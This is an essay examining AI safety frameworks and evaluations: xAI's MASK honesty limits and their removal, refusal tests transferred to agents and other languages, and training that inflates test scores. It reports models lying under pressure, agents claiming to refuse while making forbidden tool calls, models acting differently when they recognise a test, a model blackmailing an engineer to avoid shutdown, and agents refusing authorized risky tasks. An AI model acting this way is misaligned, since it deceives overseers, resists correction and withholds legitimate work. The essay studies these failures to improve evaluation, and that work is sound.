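xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, is a good case to read closely. It published three versions of its framework within a year, and one of its models exceeded a limit in the first version six days after xAI had last updated it.

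xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, 2025, dealt with two kinds of risk, malicious use and *loss of control*. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI's criterion for accepting this risk was a number: it would deploy a system if the model lied on fewer than half of the questions in a benchmark called MASK.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, since a model that sincerely gets a fact wrong isn't lying. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. An evaluator asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then creates a situation that pushes it to say something else, and compares the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the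 zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question, it has lied.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes more than 1,500 examples in six categories, including made-up statistics and requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure even when they scored well on truthfulness tests.

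xAI's reason for using MASK was that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. There is something to this. Overseers rely partly on what a model tells them about its own work, and a model that readily says false things is a poor witness.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK was a badly wrong choice of test. For Stein-Perlman, the most important danger is a model with goals of its own that behaves well so that people will trust and deploy it. Such a model would have strong reason to look honest on a benchmark. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model that does so is being too obedient, which is a strange way to measure whether people are losing control.

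Stein-Perlman had several other objections:

- A limit of 50% is far too high, and more lenient than it sounds, because evasions and refusals count as not lying. Grok 2 lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%. A model that lied on 49%, evaded 37% and was honest on 14% would meet xAI's criterion.
- If a company trained its models to score well on MASK, the score would mean less.
- A model can be honest and still have bad goals.

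A reader of the post added that any recent model would recognize the zoo question as a test. xAI had admitted in its framework that a system may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it.

The disagreement depends on whether models that lie when told to are also more likely to lie for their own purposes. xAI called it "generally understood" that deception may heighten the risk, while Stein-Perlman thought the two kinds of behavior were not closely related. Researchers could get some evidence by training one model to pursue a hidden goal, leaving a similar model unchanged, and comparing their MASK scores. Without such evidence, a low MASK score is a reason to trust a model's statements a bit more, but only a weak reason to think that people can control it.

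### The coding model that missed the limit

Grok Code Fast 1 is xAI's model for writing software. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (August 26, 2025) reports that the model lied on 71.9% of MASK questions, well above the limit. xAI thought the model's safety training might be part of the cause, because it teaches the model to answer every query that doesn't clearly express intent to do something prohibited.

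xAI gave two reasons for thinking the model was safe enough anyway. It had designed the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The model was also weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability that xAI had measured, and xAI concluded that the overall risk of misuse and loss of control was low.

The first reason is hard to accept. xAI had run the tests because people could use the model for general chat. The limit in the August framework made no exception for coding models, and it is odd to exempt a coding agent from a check on loss of control. xAI also ran MASK without the software that lets the model work as an agent, so the 71.9% measures lying in conversation. The rate during coding work could be lower or higher.

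The second reason is better. If a model can't do much damage, its dishonesty is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is an inability argument like the ones in the cyber template, and xAI could have written it into the framework by applying the limit on lying only to models above a certain level of capability. Instead, xAI applied the limit regardless of capability and made this argument after a model had exceeded the limit.

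The last section of the August framework allowed that a release's expected benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. xAI could have used this clause, but in the model card it didn't weigh any benefits against the MASK result or mention that the result was over the limit. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported the release as a violation, as Stein-Perlman had. xAI had not replied to Stein-Perlman's critique when he reposted it a week after first publishing it.

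xAI had also not specified whether the limit applied with or without reasoning, which mattered for its next model. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can skip its reasoning step when users need fast answers. Microsoft's model catalog page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives the dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so the model was under the limit in one mode and over it in the other.

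xAI's other numerical limit concerned misuse. It would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI reported that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a more general test, but not whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit. Stein-Perlman also found that Grok 4 would still give procedures for making the nerve agent sarin after xAI had reported answer rates of 0% or 1% on harmful queries. A week later it no longer did. A low rate on a private list of questions may not reveal much about what users can get by asking directly.

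### From two numbers to none

xAI has revised the framework twice since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, came out two days before California's SB 53 took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30 and refers repeatedly to the EU's Code of Practice.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
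| Limit on lying in MASK | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | None given |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | None given |
| Named capability tests | Four | The same four | None |
| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None given |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

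In each revision, xAI took wording from a new set of rules. In December it replaced its own definition of a catastrophe with California's. In June it adopted the Code's four risk areas, which METR's example also uses. This is roughly what DiMaggio and Powell's concept of coercive pressure would predict.

The June version is better in some ways. It adds harmful manipulation to the list of hazards. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and may run smaller tests after events such as a serious incident or a riskier use of the model. In earlier versions, xAI aimed to protect critical information about the models from a "motivated non-state actor". The new one also mentions insiders and state-backed attackers.

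But the two numerical limits are gone. California's SB 53 probably doesn't explain this by itself, because xAI wrote the December version to comply with that law and kept both limits in it. The law may still have contributed. It exposes large developers to fines if they break their own frameworks, up to $1 million per violation according to Stelling and colleagues, and a company can't easily be caught breaking a limit it never states.

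The trend looks worse over a longer history, because in three rounds of writing xAI went from limits on capability tests to limits on behavior, and then to no published limits. METR listed xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but the two August limits applied to how often the model answered forbidden questions and how often it lied. xAI also ran capability tests but attached no limits to them. According to Stein-Perlman, an earlier draft, which xAI never put into effect, included limits on test scores, and Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example limits on the hacking tests. Stein-Perlman notes that the draft was unclear about what those limits were for, so dropping them may have removed some confusion.

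### The June framework beside the Code

Measures 3.1 to 3.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice describe how a company should analyze each risk. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 describe how it should decide whether the risk is acceptable and what to do if it isn't. xAI's June framework follows these measures in the same order, often phrase by phrase.

| Measure | What xAI's text shares with it | What xAI's text leaves out |
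|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Background information | All eight kinds of research, in the same order | Some explanatory examples |
| 3.2 Model evaluations | All eight example methods, in the same order | Open-ended testing for unexpected behavior |
| 3.3 Risk modeling | State-of-the-art methods, building on risk scenarios | Very little |
| 3.4 Risk estimates | Probability and severity of harm | The format of the estimates |
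| 3.5 Monitoring after release | Four of eleven example methods | Access for independent evaluators |
| 4.1 Accepting a risk | Criteria for each risk, with a margin for error | Definitions of the risk tiers, and reasons for choosing them |
| 4.2 Going ahead | A promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable | Withdrawing or recalling the model |

Some of the wording is identical. Both lists of research methods end with ways to study "the effects of models on natural persons, including vulnerable groups", and both lists of evaluations end with "proxy evaluations for classified materials".

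Such copied lists are mostly harmless, but they reveal little about xAI. The Code offers them as examples for companies to choose from according to the risk. A reader of xAI's list learns that the company may use human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, but not whether it has run one, on which hazard, or with what result.

The parts xAI left out matter more. Measure 3.2 requires companies to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior, an area where Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero. Measure 3.5 also has signatories give independent evaluators access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. xAI doesn't mention this access in its section on monitoring, although it seems to provide some. It reports in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*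 (August 2026) that it gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model to test its hacking abilities.

xAI's version of Measure 4.2 changes "will" to "may", which makes the specific actions optional. Under the Code, if a risk is unacceptable, signatories "will" take certain steps, including keeping the model off the market, restricting it, or recalling it as necessary. xAI writes that it "may" take steps, and the first on its list is offering some features only to certain users. It keeps the Code's general commitment, promising in the same words that risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds.

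The biggest gap is in Measure 4.1, which requires signatories to define risk tiers for each of the main risks. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers and why using them keeps the risk acceptable. xAI mentions its risk tiers once, to say that it reviews them for each category of risk, but it never describes one. It refers several times to thresholds without giving any, and its document doesn't name any capability that would stop a release.

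xAI borrows some of its wording from Google DeepMind. It describes CBRN risk as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat, and the same phrase appears in a Google DeepMind passage that METR excerpted. Google DeepMind also defines a level at which the risk becomes serious, where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. That definition is fairly vague, but xAI's public text defines the hazard without setting a level.

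None of this proves that xAI lacks risk tiers. Signatories are supposed to follow the Code, so similar wording is partly a sign of compliance, and xAI credits the Code in its footnotes. Under the Code, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public is entitled to a summary at most, and the company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. So xAI may well have given the AI Office a version with detailed tiers.

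The Grok 4.6 model card somewhat supports this idea. xAI writes there that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that the model scores below them on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. But the card cites the public document, which contains no thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology. In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, xAI had put human experts' score on that test at 22.1%, though it gave that model only the text questions. If 67.4% is below the threshold, either the threshold is very high or it depends on something besides this score, and outsiders can't tell which.

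Confidentiality is also a weaker excuse in California than in the EU, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to thresholds. xAI could reply that it has done so by explaining that it combines test results with expert judgment. A regulator would have to decide whether that explanation is enough without the thresholds themselves.

According to the same model card, xAI now uses a variant of MASK called MASK-Rectified, on which Grok 4.6 lied 1.9% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI changed the grading and no longer counts a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, because a model pretending to work at a zoo may not be trying to deceive anyone. The change would also make the old limit of 50% almost impossible to exceed.

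The August limit was a poor measure of loss of control, but it was public and specific. An outsider could compare it with the number in a model card and see that xAI had exceeded it. The June framework covers more hazards and is closer to what regulators asked for, but only someone who had seen its thresholds could tell whether xAI had exceeded them.

### OpenAI as a control

Vague thresholds might be normal for the industry, which would make it unfair to single out xAI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful way to check this. METR's excerpts from Version 2 include two tiers for biological and chemical weapons.

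A model reaches the "High" tier if it can give novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI compares this help with what people could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "Critical" tier if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to lab equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention.

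These tiers meet the Code's first condition because they describe capabilities, and they partly meet the second. "Meaningful" help is a matter of opinion, but OpenAI names the kind of person, the baseline and the outcome, so a tester could design an experiment around them. OpenAI also won't deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and for a "Critical" model it requires safeguards during development as well. "Sufficiently" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, and Stelling and colleagues would probably object to it. Still, OpenAI's public text contains definitions that xAI's doesn't.

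METR selected these excerpts to illustrate thresholds, which biases the comparison by showing OpenAI at its most specific. OpenAI also published Version 2 in April 2025, before the Code was final, so it could not have copied the Code's final wording. The excerpts show that a company can publish tiers of this kind, so the definitions missing from xAI's text are not an unavoidable result of secrecy. They don't show that OpenAI's framework is better overall.

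METR's example framework is a second control, without the problem of timing, because METR wrote it from the finished Code. It has the same four main risks as xAI's June text and many of the same headings. METR still defined measurable tiers for several of the risks and marked where a tier was missing.

The Code's third condition requires a tier that the model hasn't reached. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has only two tiers, and GPT-6.2 Astra is already in the higher one for hacking. OpenAI would need to add a higher tier to meet the condition and to identify a later model that is even more dangerous.

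## Experiments with safety tests moved to new models and settings

Researchers can study reused tests more directly than reused frameworks, because they can run the same questions on two models, or on one model in two settings, and compare the scores. Most experiments so far concern *refusal tests*, in which an evaluator sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. Developers wrote many of these tests for English-language chatbots, but people now use the same models in dozens of languages and as agents that browse the web, run programs and change records.

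### Chat tests repeated on agents

An agent acts through *tool calls*, structured commands that other software carries out. If someone asks for a patient's records, a chatbot can only write a reply, but an agent may be able to fetch them. A developer who reuses a chat test for an agent therefore assumes a model that refuses in words will also refuse in its actions.

Early experiments gave reason to doubt this. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat but 74% when it controlled a web browser. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), models refused less often on all four benchmarks once they could look up outside information, and safety instructions usually reversed only part of the drop. Researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models.

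*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on three published benchmarks that pair a harmful question with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, reading text, labeling objects and running code. With tools, the average rate of failing to refuse rose from about 32% to 38%, and every model did worse on every benchmark. The increase ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for the open-weight model GLM-5V-Turbo.

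Giving a model tools also means giving it different instructions, which might have caused the increase in failures. Takehi and colleagues tested this on five proprietary models by varying the tools and the prompt style separately. Tools raised the failure rate by about four points with either prompt style, while prompt style changed it by half a point at most. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, and the failure rate hardly changed. So the increase seems to come from the process of using tools rather than from anything the tools reveal.

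One possible explanation is that the harmful request gets buried as tool results pile up. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, which supports this. Takehi and colleagues also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but that is weaker evidence because the model chooses how many calls to make, and a model already inclined to help may make more.

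Experiments that score actions have found larger gaps. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as a transaction without the required approval. Five open-weight models each received 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

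Gupta and colleagues looked only at requests that a model had refused in plain chat, and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Without added pressure, the share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, then made an unsafe call on about 150 of those.

Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so part of its apparent safety comes from calling tools less often in general.

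The 52% for Qwen and the six-point average increase in Takehi's experiment measure different things, because Gupta and colleagues scored actions while Takehi and colleagues scored final answers. Gupta's tool prompts also asked for specific tools by name, so the wording changed along with the setting, and the more specific request may explain some of the gap.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. They identified a pattern associated with refusal and found that it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in plain chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, usually because the model then did nothing and sometimes because it made a safer call. The weakened pattern is therefore only part of the explanation.

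A model can refuse a request in its text and still carry it out through tool calls in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, over 17,420 runs with imitation tools. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it called tools to fetch and export protected data. An evaluator who read only the text would have marked the run as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such runs even when the prompt included explicit safety instructions, and every model produced some of them.

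*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same mixture of refusals and prohibited calls. It distinguishes unsafe advice, attempted unsafe actions that are blocked, and unsafe actions that take effect. A chat test can measure only unsafe advice.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a task looked risky and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky, so agents should not simply refuse more. Whether an agent has permission often becomes clear only while it is working, so a chat test's list of harmful questions cannot measure whether the agent notices.

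### English tests repeated in other languages

In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that translated harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) cites this result as evidence that English safety training transferred poorly to other languages, but newer evidence is more mixed.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used refusal benchmark. They produced versions in 60 languages and tested eight open-weight models. They also made localized versions, which replaced some details with people, groups or events from the local culture. These are the shares of unsafe answers for four of the models:

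| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A developer who relied on the English score would have been far too confident about Olmo and too worried about Llama. Chance is unlikely to explain the Olmo result, because a model with no failures in 200 attempts probably has a true failure rate below about 1.5%. However, Neuwinger and colleagues also substituted new harmful terms in the translated versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

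*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences in a joint exercise by safety institutes and other public bodies. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in nine languages and compared the answers with those in English. The share of acceptable answers in other languages was within about 10–15% of the English share. On privacy, the English share was lower than that of the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

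The exercise also showed that a question can stop testing anything when it is used in another country. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping to copy it there would be harmless.

For the strongest models, the safety gap between English and other languages may have closed on ordinary tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores for 14 models on English prompts and on a four-language sample. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language sample than in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 lower. These figures slightly understate the gap because the four-language sample includes the English prompts. If the four languages are equally represented,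 as the sample sizes suggest, Gemini scored about 0.16 lower in the other three languages than in English.

Translation can also weaken a test. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate elaborate requests for help with weapons, terrorism and crime into Korean. On requests without local references, 12 of 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. But human testers had refined the prompts in English, mostly against American models. Given short, direct requests instead, the five open-weight models from outside Korea complied more often in Korean than in English, by an average of six percentage points. For those models, translation had apparently made the elaborate prompts less effective, and a reviewer could have wrongly concluded that the models were safer in Korean.

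The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, so they seem more cautious in that language. Some of this caution is indiscriminate, since models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, up to about twice as often.

A refusal test may mostly measure comprehension when it is run in a language the model handles poorly. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 in English and only seven in Somali, but most of the drop came from 81 Somali answers that were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. It complied with only 12 of the Somali requests. Llama also gave a helpful answer to just one of 50 harmless requests in Somali.

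The error can also go the other way. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the multilingual model Aya 101 gave harmful answers much less often in Yoruba than in English, mainly because it understood so little Yoruba. A model that can't speak the language looks dangerous if the evaluator counts refusals, but safe if the evaluator counts harmful answers. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers, by contrast, rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

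### How much the harness changes a score

Changing the harness can change a model's score about as much as switching to a different model. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with three system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. One was neutral, one added a few sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorized, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted no forbidden tool call.

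| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

A company could choose any of these prompts for a plausible reason and report 16%, 31% or 73% for GPT-5.2. The prompt also changes the ranking. GPT-5.2 comes second with safety instructions and fifth with encouragement to use tools, while DeepSeek rises from last to second.

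DeepSeek's improvement is odd, because encouraging a model to use tools should make forbidden calls more likely. Cartagena and Teixeira found that DeepSeek improved because it made fewer calls. The share of its runs with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%, and a run without tool calls counts as safe by this measure. Claude made no calls in 74% of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models scored between 11% and 24%.

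They conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgment. That seems a little harsh, because not using tools is often the right response to a harmful request. In most of the test's domains, any call to a tool that accessed data counted as forbidden, so runs with calls were bound to score badly. Measuring how often each model uses its tools on harmless requests, as Gupta and colleagues did for Command R, would be more informative.

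Avoiding tools would have the opposite effect in a test of dangerous abilities. A model that makes no tool calls in such a test appears incapable, and a developer could use that result in an inability argument. An evaluator who reuses a harness for both purposes should therefore record whether the model tried and failed or never tried.

Not every change to a prompt matters this much. Takehi's half-point effect came from changing the prompt's structure, while Cartagena and Teixeira changed what the prompt told the model to do. Gupta and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction affects models differently. Adding safety instructions reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The reasoning setting also matters, as Grok 4 Fast's two MASK results showed. To find out how a product will behave, an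 evaluator needs to test it with the prompt, tools and reasoning setting that customers will get.

Scoring adds more uncertainty, since evaluators often have another AI model judge the answers. In the joint government exercise, the AI judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. Lee, Maurya and colleagues measured judges by their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The panel of judges that did best on the original English answers scored 0.88 on them but 0.75 on answers to localized Korean prompts. A developer who translates a test therefore also has to recheck the judge. Dahir's judge, a Claude model, declined to classify 34 of 800 answers, apparently because they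 were too unpleasant, so Dahir labeled them by hand.

The definition of a refusal matters even when the judge works well. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only when a model explicitly declines because the request is harmful or disallowed. Under this definition, a model that says it lacks the right tool hasn't refused, but it hasn't shown that it would comply either. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares two automatic refusal scorers on answers in ten African languages. The newer scorer counted more refusals, perhaps partly because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

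### What a safety score measures

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others may not know whether a small difference between two models is noise.

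Many of the benchmarks (42.6%) reused data from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam for students who can't use calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, which is sensible for students, but a model's score on the exam is then little evidence of how it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues want researchers who reuse a dataset to document what they changed and compare results on the old and new versions.

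The review covers language model benchmarks in general, and only about 8% of them concern alignment. It also leaves out the private tests that companies run before a release. Its percentages are therefore a warning about common practice but don't show how many safety tests are invalid.

*Safetywashing* (2024) gives more direct evidence about safety tests. The title means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The researchers combined models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score and checked how closely safety results followed it. Around half of the safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of attacks, were closely tied to general capability or to the computing power used in training. Tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had much weaker ties.

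This is a particular problem for reused tests, because a new model is usually more capable than the old one. If a company runs last year's truthfulness test on this year's model and gets a better score, the model may simply know more. That could help someone who asks about a medicine. But the better score doesn't show that the company's safety work has improved or that the model is less willing to deceive, which is why MASK scores honesty separately.

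Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for weaponization risk tended to get worse as models became more capable. A reviewer therefore can't correct for capability by discounting every improvement, and has to know whether greater capability tends to improve or worsen the score on each test.

Newer experiments have found the same problem within single tests. The Somali and Yoruba results depended heavily on whether a model could process the language. Yang and colleagues designed AgentBoundary to distinguish an agent that refuses a task from one that can't do it, since both would look the same in a simple count of completed tasks.

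None of these experiments measured harm in use, and even a valid test of refusal wouldn't. Researchers or benchmark designers wrote the requests, so the mix may be very different from what real users ask for. The tools in Cartagena and Teixeira's test were simulated, so nobody lost any data. *SafeArena* (2025) comes somewhat closer by recording whether web agents finish harmful tasks as well as whether they refuse, though finishing a task in the test doesn't harm anyone.

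These experiments help estimate how a safeguard's chance of stopping a hazard changes when a developer moves it to a new setting, but not how likely the hazard is or how much damage it would do. A six-point rise in failures could be trivial if the answers are easy to find elsewhere, or very serious if one of them helps someone make a weapon.

### Training on the test

A score can also improve because the developer has trained the model on something similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic. In 2025 the company published fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could do something clearly wrong to achieve its goals. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer to prevent this.

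Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

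Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated the problem on the test itself, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not improve results on Anthropic's automated audit, which looked for bad behavior in a wider range of situations. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

Another kind of training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The test looked quite different, because in it the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. The conversations still produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement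 of how Claude should behave) also helped. In one experiment, these documents combined with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of the safety training was ordinary chat without tools. That had worked for chatbots but did not prepare the models to act as agents, which fits the results of the refusal experiments. Adding tool descriptions to some of the chat training, along with more varied system prompts, made the models improve faster on the scenarios, even though the tools did not help with the requests.

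This is some of the best evidence that a developer can improve a test score without improving much else, because Anthropic could retrain the same model in different ways and compare the results. But it comes from one company's models, and the audit has gaps too. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations that neither the scenarios nor the audit cover.

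Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. To reduce this risk, Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included them. The models could still have noticed that the situation was artificial. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. This idea has some support, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

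If they are right, the score depends partly on how the model classifies the text it is given. A later model trained on text about the blackmail scenario may treat the same words as a famous safety test and behave well for that reason. Evaluators could estimate this effect by giving one model two versions of a scenario that offer the same choice, one as published and one rewritten to resemble ordinary work. Without such a comparison, a low rate of misbehavior on a well-known scenario is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary work.

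### The case for keeping a test fixed

Safety tests lose their meaning easily, but if they were replaced every year, nobody could tell whether models were getting safer. For example, GPT-4 did very badly on translated requests in 2023, and GPT-5.5 showed no language gap on AIR-BENCH Live in 2026. The two tests used different prompts, languages and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

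This is a good reason to keep old tests, but not to rely on them alone. Takehi and colleagues needed existing benchmarks to measure the effect of tools, because the benchmarks let them hold the questions constant while changing the setting. Kutasov and colleagues learned the most by running a fixed test alongside a separate audit, because training on similar cases would have looked like a success on the fixed test alone.

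When a test needs replacing, evaluators can run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, in line with the comparison Bean and colleagues recommend. If both versions rank the models similarly, the old results remain useful for judging the new ones. If they don't, the evaluators know there is a break in the trend. Running both versions takes more work than running one, but misreading several years of results would be much worse.

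A fixed test is also less useful once models reach the maximum score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live. Rerunning those questions on their successors could still reveal that a model had become less safe, but it couldn't show which of two models with perfect scores was safer. The easier cyber tests similarly failed to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its predecessor.

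Readers of the trend also need to know which models were trained on material similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored at or near zero on blackmail, so an outsider would have rated them about equal. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios like the test. In situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often.

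## Inquiries and leaks: aircraft, oil spills and security audits

Outsiders can often rerun a public benchmark, but they can rarely inspect the system behind a company's safety document. Accident inquiries, legislative hearings and leaks sometimes let them do so. Three cases from outside AI safety are detailed enough to compare what people wrote with what they had built or done: a British military aircraft, oil companies' plans for spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and a startup that helped companies pass security audits. The evidence on the aircraft comes from a two-year official inquiry, and the evidence on the oil plans comes from a congressional hearing. The evidence on the startup is mostly anonymous accusations, so that case deserves much less confidence.

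### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Nimrod MR2 was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane developed from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan. According to the defence secretary's account, reproduced in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007), the crew received fire and smoke warnings about 90 seconds after taking on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker aircraft. They turned toward Kandahar, but the plane exploded six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire, because it broke out in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

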